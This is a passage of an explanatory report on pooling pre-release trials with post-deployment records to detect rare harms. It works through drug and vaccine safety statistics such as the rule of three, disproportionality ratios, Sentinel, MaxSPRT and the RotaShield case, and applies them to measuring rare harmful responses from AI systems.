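# Pooling pre-deployment trials with post-deployment records to detect rare AI harms

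## Why short trials miss rare harms

Some products seriously harm a very small share of the people who use them. Trials before release usually involve too few people, over too short a time, to reveal such harms. Drug regulators and medical researchers therefore combine trial results with long records of real use. A trial here is a planned test on a limited number of people, cases or prompts. Post-deployment records are data from real use after release, such as health records, crash reports or stored conversations. Pooling means combining several of these sources into one estimate, with weights that reflect how precise each source is and how biased it may be.

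Developers of AI systems face a similar problem. They can test a new chatbot on thousands of prompts before release, but a harm that affects one user in 100,000 will probably not appear in the results. Much of the evidence that could later reveal it is in the developers' own logs, which store users' messages and the system's responses and actions. How far the medical methods apply to AI depends first on what a trial can detect, which is largely a matter of arithmetic.

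### Zero events and the rule of three

A trial with no cases of a harm is more reassuring if it had more exposure, meaning the amount of use in which the harm could have occurred. Researchers count exposure in people, person-years (one person followed for one year), conversations or miles.

Call the true rate of harm p, and let n be the number of independent exposures. Each exposure passes without harm with probability 1 − p, so all n of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result. Statisticians conventionally look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

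(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Thus, after n exposures with no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Some statisticians use 2.5% instead of 5%, as in a note from the University of York, because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. This raises the bound to about 3.7/n.

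After 3,000 exposures with no observed harm, the true rate of harm could still be 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, researchers must study 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a 1-in-1,000 drug reaction, according to Beasley and Tamura in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*. If 20 million people then took the drug, 20,000 would suffer the reaction.

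Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the highest risk consistent with the data ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 120 in 1,000, depending on the series.

The bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, not a best estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for medical imaging whose first 167 patients had no serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's risk, and few radiologists would take that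 as their best guess. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior distribution, which describes what one believed before seeing the data. They centre it on the old agent's rate and get an average estimate of 0.022%.

That figure is somewhat suspect too. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the data provide little evidence of a difference between the two agents. Most of the nearly sevenfold drop in the estimate comes from the shape of the chosen prior, and with so few exposures, any single estimate depends more on the analyst's assumptions than on the product's actual risk.

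### Harms that also happen to non-users

The rule of three works best for a harm that only the product could cause. Most serious harms, such as heart attacks and suicides, also happen to people who never used the product. The rate among comparable non-users is called the background rate. A single heart attack in a trial therefore doesn't prove that the product caused it, and researchers need a second group for comparison. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), the international guideline on how many people companies should study before a drug is approved, notes that a placebo group shows the background rate directly, while a comparison with another active drug does not.

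How large must the two groups be? An introductory article, *Statistical primer*, gives this approximate formula for the number of people in each group:

n = [ z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the product, p₂ is the risk with it, and p̄ is their average. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance that the trial detects a real difference, and is 0.842 for 80% power.

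If a harm has a yearly background risk of 1 in 1,000 and a product doubles it, then p₁ = 0.001, p₂ = 0.002 and p̄ = 0.0015. Both square roots are about 0.0547. The bracket is 1.96 × 0.0547 + 0.842 × 0.0547, or about 0.153, and its square is about 0.0235. Dividing by (0.001)² gives about 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in all, each followed for a year.

The number is so large because the trial needs enough cases to distinguish a real difference between the groups from chance. In a trial of that size, we would expect about 23.5 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two counts by about 8.4 cases, the square root of the 70.5 cases expected in total. The expected difference of 23.5 cases is 2.8 times that, which is just enough because the two z-values add up to 2.8.

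The background rate matters as much as the size of the harm, because a slight increase in a common harm is much harder to detect than a new harm that injures the same number of people. Suppose the product always adds 1 case per 1,000 people. With no background cases, the formula gives about 7,850 people per group, close to the 7,905 that Beasley and Tamura calculated with an exact test. They considered even that number practically impossible for trials of psychiatric drugs. With a background rate of 1 in 100, detecting the same added harm requires about 163,000 people per group. Smaller relative effects also require larger trials. If a product raises a 1-in-1,000 risk by half instead of doubling it, the trial needs about 78,000 people per group.

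### How large and how long drug trials are

Drug companies rarely come near these numbers. For drugs that treat non-life-threatening conditions over the long term, the ICH guideline sets the expected total at about 1,500 people, including those who take the drug only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. The regulators reasoned that most reactions first appear within a few months, and they did not expect such a programme to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, if a reaction occurs in none of the 1,500 people, its true risk could still be as high as 1 in 500. If it occurs in none of the 100 people followed for a year, the risk over that year could still be as high as 3%.

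The number of people who take a drug before approval is roughly in line with the guideline for ordinary drugs and well below it for others. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. The median medicine had been given to 1,787 people before approval, or 333 if it treated a rare disease. Detecting the doubled risk in the example above would take about thirteen times as many treated people as the overall median. The yearly median also fell, from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017, as companies developed more drugs for rare diseases and narrow groups of patients.

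Bouwman and colleagues also report that only 54% of the ordinary medicines for long-term use met the six-month recommendation. This figure probably overstates the shortfall, because they treated 57 of the 154 medicines as failures when they had no usable six-month count for them. Only 14 had a documented count below 300.

Vaccine trials are larger (the same study found a median of 9,772 people), but healthy people receive vaccines, and the harms from vaccines can be far rarer. The National Academies' *Priorities for the National Vaccine Plan* (2010) puts the rate of some of these harms near one in a million. At that rate, a trial with 100,000 vaccinated people would have less than a one in ten chance of including even one case.

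The National Academies object to regulators demanding much bigger trials because people would keep dying of a preventable disease while the evidence accumulated. The FDA, the US drug regulator, also notes in a set of slides that trials typically have the statistical power to show a drug's key benefits but not to evaluate its risks.

### What size alone would not fix

Even a very large trial can miss a harm if the people most at risk never enter it. Companies tend to exclude patients who have other illnesses or take several medicines. *Quantification of Age and Sex Ratio Differences between Trial and Target Population* (Serra-Burriel, Schlossmacher and Vokinger, 2026) compared trial participants with the American patients the drugs were meant for. Participants were on average 4.8 years younger, and the share of women was 4.3 percentage points lower. For diseases whose average patient is over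 70, the age gap was almost ten years. These averages probably understate the problem, because the study measured only age and sex, and patients of the same age can differ greatly in frailty.

Trials can also be too short for a harm to appear. According to the EU's assessment report, none of the 1,165 people treated with ingenol mebutate, a gel for a skin condition, during its development used it for more than three days. It left the EU market in 2020 because of a link to skin cancer, which takes far longer than three days to appear.

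Trials can also record a harm unreliably when investigators did not plan to measure it. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, describe trials of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease in which more of the treated patients seemed to develop pneumonia. The investigators had not chosen pneumonia as an outcome in advance and had no X-rays or laboratory tests to confirm it, so some of the cases may have been flare-ups of the lung disease. When such errors are equally common in both groups, they tend to hide a real difference, and the trial can miss the harm.

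### What post-deployment records add and what they lose

Records of real use help with most of these problems. They can cover far more people than trials do, over years, and they include the old, the pregnant and the seriously ill. According to the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Use of Registries in Product Safety Assessment* (2014), a registry that follows everyone with a disease, whatever their treatment, also supplies the background rate against which to judge a new drug.

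Post-deployment records lack random assignment. A randomised trial assigns the product by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. Outside trials, doctors and patients choose, often for reasons related to the outcome. This creates confounding, which is a difference between users and non-users, other than the product, that affects the outcome. Singh and Loke give an example from type 2 diabetes. Doctors tend to prescribe metformin early and to keep another class of drugs, the thiazolidinediones, for patients whose diabetes is poorly controlled. If patients on thiazolidinediones have more heart attacks, the cause may be the drug or their worse diabetes. Confounding can also make a product look better than it is, as when mostly healthy people get vaccinated and their good health is attributed to the vaccine.

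More records of the same kind make the estimate more precise but do not remove the confounding. A better comparison can reduce it. Doctors have no obvious reason to send sicker patients to one thiazolidinedione over the other, so comparing those two drugs is less open to confounding than comparing either with metformin.

Researchers disagree about how much the loss of randomisation matters in practice. Singh and Loke cite a review of 58 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in which the 95% confidence intervals from trials and from observational studies overlapped 93% of the time. This is encouraging for common harms but weak evidence about rare ones, because intervals based on a handful of cases are so wide that they overlap even when the underlying answers differ.

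### From drugs to AI systems

An AI study has the same basic parts, but its unit of exposure is less obvious. It may be a person, a conversation or a single task done by an agent (an AI system that acts over many steps). The choice changes the reported rate of harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a regular user has 300 conversations a year. If the failures are independent, about 3% of such users will receive a dangerous answer within the year.

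Independence is doubtful in AI tests. A model that handles one wording of a question safely will probably handle most other wordings safely too, so 3,000 rewordings do not amount to 3,000 independent exposures. A developer who divides 3 by the number of prompts will get an upper bound on the harm rate that is too low.

The misbehaviour rate, the share of responses that a fixed grading procedure labels as undesired, also differs from the rate of injury. A user may ignore an undesired response or may never have been at risk from it, and someone may come to harm after a long series of conversations in which every response looked acceptable.

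The right calculation depends on whether the harm also occurs without the chatbot. People who do not use a chatbot receive no responses from it, so the rule of three can be used for undesired responses if the grader (the AI model or classifier that labels them) makes few mistakes. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless responses creates an artificial background rate. Suicide and psychosis among users have a real background rate, so they require the much larger sample sizes of a two-group comparison.

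| Part of the study | Drug | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A fixed compound at a known dose | A model version with its instructions and safeguards, which the developer may change after release |
| Trial | Patients whom chance assigns to the drug or a placebo | Test prompts, or volunteers whom chance assigns to use the system or not |
| Exposure | A person or a person-year of treatment | A person, a conversation or an agent's task |
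| Outcome | A diagnosis, a hospital admission or a death | An undesired response, or a harm to a person |
| Background rate | The rate among comparable untreated patients | For harms to people, the rate among comparable non-users |
| Post-deployment records | Health records, insurance claims, reports of suspected reactions | The developer's logs, and health records if someone can match them to users |
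| Likely confounding | Sicker patients may get the newer drug | People already in distress may use a chatbot more |

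## How harms are found after release: reports, health records and repeated testing

After a drug or vaccine goes on sale, doctors and patients who report suspected reactions often provide the first sign of a rare harm. Researchers then look for the same harm in health records, which also cover people who reported nothing and people who never used the product. For some products, especially new vaccines, they repeat the analysis every week or month as new records arrive.

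At this stage researchers look for signals, which are patterns in the data that suggest a harm but do not yet prove it. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* cites an international definition that requires a signal to be likely enough "to justify verificatory action".

### Voluntary reports

The FDA handles about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, foods and other products. In March 2026 it began merging its seven databases into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

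To find signals among so many reports, analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Here is an invented example:

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 / 0.01 = 3

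The reporting odds ratio compares the odds instead:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (30 × 99,000) / (970 × 1,000) ≈ 3.06

The two results are close because liver failure accounts for only a small share of the reports in either row. A ratio of 3 means that liver failure makes up about three times as large a share of the reports about drug X as of the reports about other drugs, not that the drug triples the risk. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends calling such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", a term that does not imply that the drug caused the harm.

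These ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If drug X and liver failure were unrelated, we would expect about 10.2 reports of them together (1,000 × 1,030 / 101,000). The observed count in the table is 2.9 times that. A rarely used drug with one report of a reaction and an expected count of 0.02 has a ratio of 50, but that one report could be a coincidence.

Bayesian shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each ratio towards 1, the value for no association. Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2017), in *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, use this formula for reports, where N is the observed count and E the expected count:

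s = (N + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)

The added halves change the ratio substantially only when the counts are small. Drug X's ratio falls from 2.94 to 2.85, while the rarely used drug's ratio falls from 50 to 2.88. The two scores are now almost equal, although the evidence for drug X is far stronger. Analysts can therefore rank drugs by the lower end of each score's plausible range. The lower 5% limit is about 2.1 for drug X and 0.3 for the other drug.

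Shrinkage deals with chance, but it can't turn reports into a rate of harm. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = users × risk × share of cases that someone reports

A reporting database contains only the number of reports, not the number of cases. Fifteen reports could come from 15 cases, or from 1,500 cases of which people reported 1%. According to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, voluntary reports capture an extremely small percentage of events. Companies can also fail to pass reports on. In March 2026, the FDA warned Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, about three deaths it had not reported (PharmTech, 2026).

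The reporting odds ratio partly avoids this problem. The number of users cancels out because it affects a and b equally. If doctors report all reactions to a new drug more readily than reactions to old drugs, that cancels out too. Publicity about one reaction to one drug does not cancel out. If a news story makes doctors twice as likely to report liver failure after drug X, a rises from 30 to 60 and the ratio doubles, although the drug is no more dangerous. The ratio can also be too low. If a drug causes many headaches, the headache reports increase b and lower the ratio for liver failure.

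People in the United States are currently disputing how fully vaccine injuries are reported. In October 2026 the health department proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argues that the present system misses injuries. CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion piece from a University of Minnesota research centre, objects that payment would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rose. Both can be right, since more complete reporting would help reviewers notice unusual cases but would prevent them from comparing the new counts directly with those from earlier years.

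Reports work best for rare, striking reactions. If a 70-year-old has a heart attack, a doctor has little reason to suspect a recently prescribed drug, so a drug that raises the rate of a common illness may produce few reports.

### Records that cover a whole population

Health records and insurance claims supply the missing denominator, because they include people who took the drug and stayed well. The most direct way to use them is a cohort study. Researchers identify people who start a drug and a comparison group who do not, follow both groups, and divide each group's cases by its person-years. If users have 60 heart attacks in 20,000 person-years and the comparison group has 80 in 40,000, the rates are 3 and 2 per 1,000 person-years, which gives a rate ratio of 1.5.

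To reduce confounding, researchers often compare new users of the drug with new users of another drug for the same illness. They may also calculate each patient's propensity score, the probability that a doctor would choose the drug for someone with that patient's recorded diagnoses, prescriptions and other traits. Comparing patients with similar scores balances the recorded traits, but it doesn't correct for unrecorded traits that affect doctors' choices, which may include frailty.

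The self-controlled case series controls for many unrecorded traits by comparing each person with themselves at another time. It needs data only on people who suffered the harm. Researchers define a risk window after each exposure, such as the three weeks after a vaccination, and check whether the harm occurs in that window more often than expected from the window's length.

Suppose person i has a baseline rate of harm λᵢ, and the product multiplies it by ρ during a risk window of length t₁. The rest of the observation period has length t₀. The expected number of events is λᵢρt₁ inside the window and λᵢt₀ outside it. If the person had one event, the probability that it fell inside the window is

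ρt₁ / (ρt₁ + t₀)

The baseline rate λᵢ has cancelled out, and so have all the traits that affect it and stay constant over the period, such as genes, sex and chronic illness, whether or not anyone recorded them.

Suppose 100 vaccinated infants had a bowel obstruction, and each was observed for 42 weeks, including a three-week risk window. If 20 of the obstructions fell inside the window, the rate was 6.7 a week there and about 2.1 a week in the other 39 weeks, so the estimate of ρ is 3.25. If the vaccine had no effect, we would expect about 6 obstructions in the window, so it probably caused about 14 of the 20.

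Traits that change over time can still bias the results. An infant's risk of bowel obstruction varies with age, and vaccinations happen at set ages, so the analysis must adjust for age. A doctor may also prescribe a drug for early symptoms of an undiagnosed illness, which makes the drug seem to cause the illness. The design works well for sudden harms that soon follow a brief exposure, but poorly for cancers that take years to develop, because they have no clear risk window.

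Sequence symmetry analysis is simpler still. Researchers take patients who started both the suspected drug and a second drug that treats the suspected side effect, and count which came first. If the suspected drug doesn't cause the side effect and prescribing habits are stable, the two orders should be about equally common. If 300 patients started the suspected drug first and 200 started the other drug first, the ratio is 1.5 instead of about 1. Arnaud (2017), in *Methods for safety signal detection in healthcare*, considers this perhaps the most suitable method for routine use, because regulators and doctors can easily understand it and it gives an estimate of risk.

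*Methods for drug safety signal detection using routinely collected observational electronic health care data* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reviews 101 studies of such methods. The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen true reaction higher than a randomly chosen drug-event pair with no causal link. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

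Among studies that compared several methods on many drugs, the best average AUC was 0.81, for a self-controlled cohort. This method compares the rate of harm among users while they take a drug with the rate among the same people while they do not. An AUC of 0.81 means that it ranked a drug-event pair with no causal link above a true reaction about one time in five. Ordinary new-user cohorts had average AUCs as low as 0.47 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Yet in two papers the best method was a new-user cohort that used another drug as the comparison and propensity scores built from a very large number of recorded traits. The choice of comparison group therefore seems to matter at least as much as the general type of study.

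These averages also hide differences between harms. Only 10 of the 101 studies reported accuracy separately by drug and outcome, so a researcher studying one harm has little evidence about which method would suit it.

### Negative controls and calibration

Researchers can check for hidden bias by running the same analysis on negative controls, which are pairs of a drug and an event that the drug does not cause. If the method works, its estimates for these pairs should scatter around a rate ratio of 1. If most of them come out at 1.3, an estimate of 1.3 for a new drug is no reason for alarm.

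Harpaz and colleagues describe a widely used benchmark of 165 established reactions and 234 negative controls, covering 181 drugs and four serious events, including heart attack and acute liver injury. They left out 40 of the negative controls because other researchers suspected that the drugs might cause the events. It is hard to be sure that a drug does not cause a given event, and a wrongly chosen control makes a good method look biased.

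Empirical calibration goes further and uses the negative controls to correct the result. Researchers take the logarithm of each control's rate ratio and estimate the mean m and the standard deviation s of the method's errors, after allowing for chance. For a new drug with rate ratio RR and standard error SE (the usual measure of chance error, on the same logarithmic scale), they then calculate

z = (ln RR − m) / √(s² + SE²)

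Suppose a study finds a rate ratio of 1.5, whose natural log is 0.405, with a standard error of 0.1 on the log scale. The ordinary calculation gives z = 0.405 / 0.1, or about 4.1, which looks conclusive. If the negative controls have m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the calibrated value is 0.305 / √0.05, or about 1.4. With no true effect, a value at least this far from zero in either direction would occur about 17% of the time.

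More data would hardly help in this example, because z would rise only to 1.5 even if the standard error fell to zero. The correction depends on the negative controls being subject to the same kinds of bias as the drug under study. If doctors reserve the new drug, but not the control drugs, for their sickest patients, the calibrated result will still be wrong.

### Sentinel: sending the question to the data

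Detecting a rare harm may require more patients than any single insurer covers. The sample-size formula for two groups gives about 2.35 million people per group to detect a doubling of a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. In 2007 the US Congress required the FDA to build a system for monitoring drugs with electronic health data. The FDA launched the full Sentinel System in February 2016, after a pilot.

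The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* explains that insurers and health care organisations keep their own patient records and control who can use them, so Sentinel has no central store. Each data partner converts its records into the same format, the Sentinel Common Data Model. To answer a question from the FDA, every partner runs the same program on its own records and sends the de-identified results to a coordinating centre.

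For many questions, partners can share summaries instead of individual records. If each partner returns the number of cases and person-years for users and non-users in every age group, the centre can add up the numbers and calculate an age-adjusted rate ratio without seeing anyone's record. This might also work for AI developers' logs.

The common format matters because a program that reads one insurer's codes correctly might misread another's. Before the centre approves new data, automatic checks look for missing tables and contradictory entries. Staff then compare the data with the partner's previous delivery and ask about unexplained changes.

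By October 2025 the Sentinel Initiative had counted 405 million patients with both medical and drug coverage for at least one day, with 1.5 billion person-years of data. New data were still coming in for about 139 million people. The database has 541.5 million patient identifiers, but someone who changes insurers may have several. The study of a doubling of a 1-in-100,000 risk would need only about 0.3% of these person-years, if enough people had taken the drug.

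The average patient has less than four years of data, which is a short time in which to detect a slow-growing cancer. Insurance claims also lack many clinical details. Matheny (2024) notes in *Opportunities and Challenges in the use of Large Language Models* that claims cannot be used to identify some groups of patients or some outcomes. When the FDA judges Sentinel insufficient for a serious concern, it can require a separate study. Still, the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel* lists 123 drug studies since 2016 that contributed to FDA regulatory actions or discussion.

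### Testing as the data arrive

Regulators don't want to wait years for one final analysis while people continue to use a harmful product, but repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. An analyst who tests once at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five equally spaced tests on growing data raise this to about 14%, ten raise it to about 19%, and testing indefinitely makes a false alarm practically certain. The risk rises because cases sometimes cluster by chance, and each extra test could fall during such a cluster.

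Vaccine researchers often use the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%. Let μ be the number of cases that the background rate predicts so far, and C the number observed. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R, the expected number is Rμ. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events, the data are more probable under this hypothesis than under no effect by a factor of

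Rᶜ × e^(−(R − 1)μ)

Nobody knows R in advance. An older sequential test required researchers to choose a value, and a poor choice could delay detection. MaxSPRT uses the value that best fits the data, R = C/μ. Taking the logarithm gives the test statistic when C is larger than μ:

LLR = C × ln(C/μ) − (C − μ)

The statistic is zero when C is at or below μ. Researchers signal a possible harm as soon as the statistic reaches a threshold. They calculate the threshold by computer so that, if there is no real effect, the chance of ever reaching it is 5%. It depends on how long they plan to watch, and is about 3.47 if they will stop once μ reaches 10.

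Suppose the background rate predicts one case every four weeks:

| Week | Expected cases so far (μ) | Observed cases so far (C) | LLR | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.39 | No |
| 8 | 2.0 | 6 | 2.59 | No |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8 | 3.81 | Yes |

At week 8, an ordinary one-time test would already have raised an alarm, because the chance of seeing six or more cases when we expect two is only 1.7%. MaxSPRT requires stronger evidence because it checks the data every week, so in this example it signals two weeks later.

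MaxSPRT corrects only for repeated looks. If old records understate the true background rate by a sixth, about 480 cases will have followed a harmless vaccine when μ reaches 400, and the statistic will be about 7.5, far above the threshold. Researchers can avoid relying on old rates with a version of the test that compares each vaccinated person's risk window with another period in the same person's life.

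The test also performs badly when researchers use it to rank many drugs at once. Coste and colleagues cite AUCs between 0.23 and 0.38 for MaxSPRT and a related method, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because the statistic grows with the amount of data, so a popular drug with a slight bias can outrank a rarely used drug that causes real harm. This is less of a problem in vaccine monitoring, where researchers choose a few outcomes in advance and know when to expect them.

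### The RotaShield vaccine

RotaShield was the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In 27 trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of the intestine slides into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants on placebo. The rates were about 5.0 and 2.2 per 10,000, but if the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the larger, vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The FDA approved the vaccine on 31 August 1998, and the manufacturer listed intussusception as a possible reaction in the package insert, according to the National Academies.

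By late May 1999, VAERS had received nine reports of intussusception after vaccination, and federal researchers began an investigation in 19 states. By July there were 15 reports, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended postponing further doses. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* (Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues, 2001) describes the investigation.

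The 15 reports of intussusception did not by themselves show that the vaccine was dangerous. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the background rate at 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000 infants during the first year of life. If the risk were even throughout that year, 10 to 14 infants would develop intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine* noted that the number of reports might not have been higher than expected.

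The CDC's investigations then showed that the danger was real. They estimated one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants and found no added risk after the third dose or more than three weeks after any dose. This timing makes confounding an unlikely explanation, because lasting differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated families would not disappear after three weeks. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999. Some researchers later argued that the risk had been much smaller than the CDC believed, as Jaffe reports in *Good news on rotavirus vax?*

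The final estimate also shows how incomplete the reports were. Infants received at most three doses each, so 1.5 million doses reached at least 500,000 infants. At one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants, that means at least 50 to 100 extra cases, but VAERS had only 15 reports by July. By September, after the halt and the publicity, there were 99, according to Greene's *Rotavirus Vaccine and Intussusception*. Since the added risk lasts only three weeks after a dose, most of the new reports were probably late reports of earlier cases.

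Weekly testing of linked health records could have detected the harm much sooner. Among 40,000 vaccinated infants, we would expect about 0.9 coincidental cases in the three weeks after the first dose. If most of the excess follows that dose, we would also expect roughly 4 to 8 cases caused by the vaccine. Five cases would give a MaxSPRT statistic of 4.4, enough for a signal in the design above.

Developers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, ran trials with more than 60,000 infants, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, as the Sentinel Initiative notes. Neither vaccine showed a clear increase in that risk. For RotaTeq, the estimated relative risk was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the trial did not rule out a substantial increase.

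After licensing, researchers in several countries found 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. That is 0.3 to 1.8 extra cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants. The larger trials could rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, but researchers needed post-deployment records to find the smaller risk.

Monitoring has since detected even rarer harms. In KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, the vaccine researcher Peter Hotez cites blood clots after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, at a rate of about 1 in 500,000. A trial would need 1.5 million vaccinated people to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case.

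### Combining reports with health records

Reports and health records have different weaknesses, so using both should give better results than using either alone. Li, Ryan and colleagues (2015) tested this in *A Method to Combine Signals from Spontaneous Reporting Systems and Observational Healthcare Data*, using the benchmark of 165 true reactions and 234 negative controls. They scored each drug-reaction pair in each source and then combined the scores.

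| Sources | AUC of reports alone | AUC of health data alone | AUC combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and a large network of health records | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Reports and insurance claims | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

With the combined scores, the chance of ranking a harmless pair above a true reaction fell from 24% to 18% in the comparison with health records. Adding health records from a single medical centre did not improve the ranking, probably because they included too few cases of these reactions.

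Harpaz and colleagues combined reports, insurance claims and the search histories of 80 million users of Google, Bing and Yahoo. For the search data, they counted how many people searched for a reaction in the 60 days after their first search for a drug, and compared this with how many of the same people did so in the 60 days before. Combining sources raised the AUC by 0.04 to 0.09.

These gains may be smaller for new harms. Doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have read about, so reports tend to look accurate on a benchmark of well-known reactions. To get closer to real use, Harpaz and colleagues also analysed 62 reactions that the FDA had added to drug labels in 2013, using only data from before each change. Combining sources gained between 7 and 22 months of warning time. This is stronger evidence that combining sources helps, although 62 reactions is a small sample.

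*Integrating electronic health records with other data sources for postmarket drug safety signal identification* (2024), a review of 17 studies, found that no single source consistently gave the best evidence. In five of the studies, researchers used reports to choose which reactions to look for and then checked for them in health records. Most of the 17 studies adjusted little or not at all for confounding, so agreement between two sources did not always mean that the drug had caused the reaction.

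After a public warning about a drug reaction, people submit more reports of it, including reports of events from before the warning, while doctors give the drug to fewer at-risk patients. This can make the reaction easier to detect in reports but harder to detect in health records.

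## Pooling small trials when events are few

Besides searching health records, researchers can combine many small randomised trials in a meta-analysis, which keeps the benefit of random assignment and may include enough cases to detect a rare harm. When cases are few, whether a drug looks harmful can depend on how researchers combine the trials.

### Comparing people within the same trial

The obvious method is to add up all the cases among people on the drug and all the cases among people not on it. This can give the wrong answer, as in this invented example:

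| | Heart attacks on the drug | Heart attacks in the control group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, low-risk patients | 6 of 3,000 (0.2%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 2 |
| Trial B, high-risk patients | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 2 |
| Raw totals | 26 of 4,000 (0.65%) | 31 of 4,000 (0.78%) | 0.84 |

The drug doubled the risk in both trials, yet the totals suggest that it prevents heart attacks. Three-quarters of the people on the drug were in the low-risk trial, while three-quarters of the control patients were in the high-risk one. Randomisation made the groups comparable within each trial, but adding the columns brings confounding back because it mostly compares low-risk patients with high-risk ones.

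Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, checked 157 meta-analyses and found that adding raw totals changed the direction of the effect in nine. The problem is uncommon, and none of the nine effects was close to statistical significance, but it is easy to avoid.

To avoid it, researchers calculate the effect within each trial and then average the results. They often use the odds ratio. If a people on the drug had the harm and b did not, and c people in the control group had it and d did not, then

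OR = (a × d) / (b × c)

variance of ln OR ≈ 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

The standard method weights each trial by 1 divided by its variance. Trials A and B have 4,000 people each, but their variances are about 1.17 and 0.085, so trial B gets about 14 times the weight. The weight depends far more on the number of cases than on the number of people. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that the drug has the same effect in every trial, while a random-effects analysis allows the effect to vary. With few cases, it is hard to tell which assumption is right.

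### Trials with no cases

If one group has no cases, the variance formula divides by zero. The usual fix is a continuity correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of people with and without the event in each group. This can make a drug appear to have an effect even when there were no cases in either group. Suppose a trial has 200 people on the drug, 100 in the control group and no cases at all. After the correction, the odds ratio is (0.5 / 200.5) / (0.5 / 100.5), or about 0.5, as if the drug halved the risk. A treatment-arm correction adds more to the larger group. Here it could add 2/3 to each of the drug group's numbers and 1/3 to each of the control group's, which gives an odds ratio of 1.

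Other methods need no correction in most cases. The Mantel-Haenszel method adds across trials before it divides, where N is the number of people in a trial:

OR = Σ(a × d / N) / Σ(b × c / N)

A zero in one trial therefore does not bias the result. For trials A and B, the result is 2.02, which is correct. The method fails if no trial has any cases in its control group, as *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) points out. Some software adds 0.5 anyway, which brings back the bias.

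Peto's method compares the observed number of cases on the drug, O, with the number E that we would expect if the drug had no effect. If a trial has m cases in total, and the share of its patients on the drug is s, then E = m × s. The variance V is about m × s × (1 − s) when cases are rare. The pooled result is

ln OR = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

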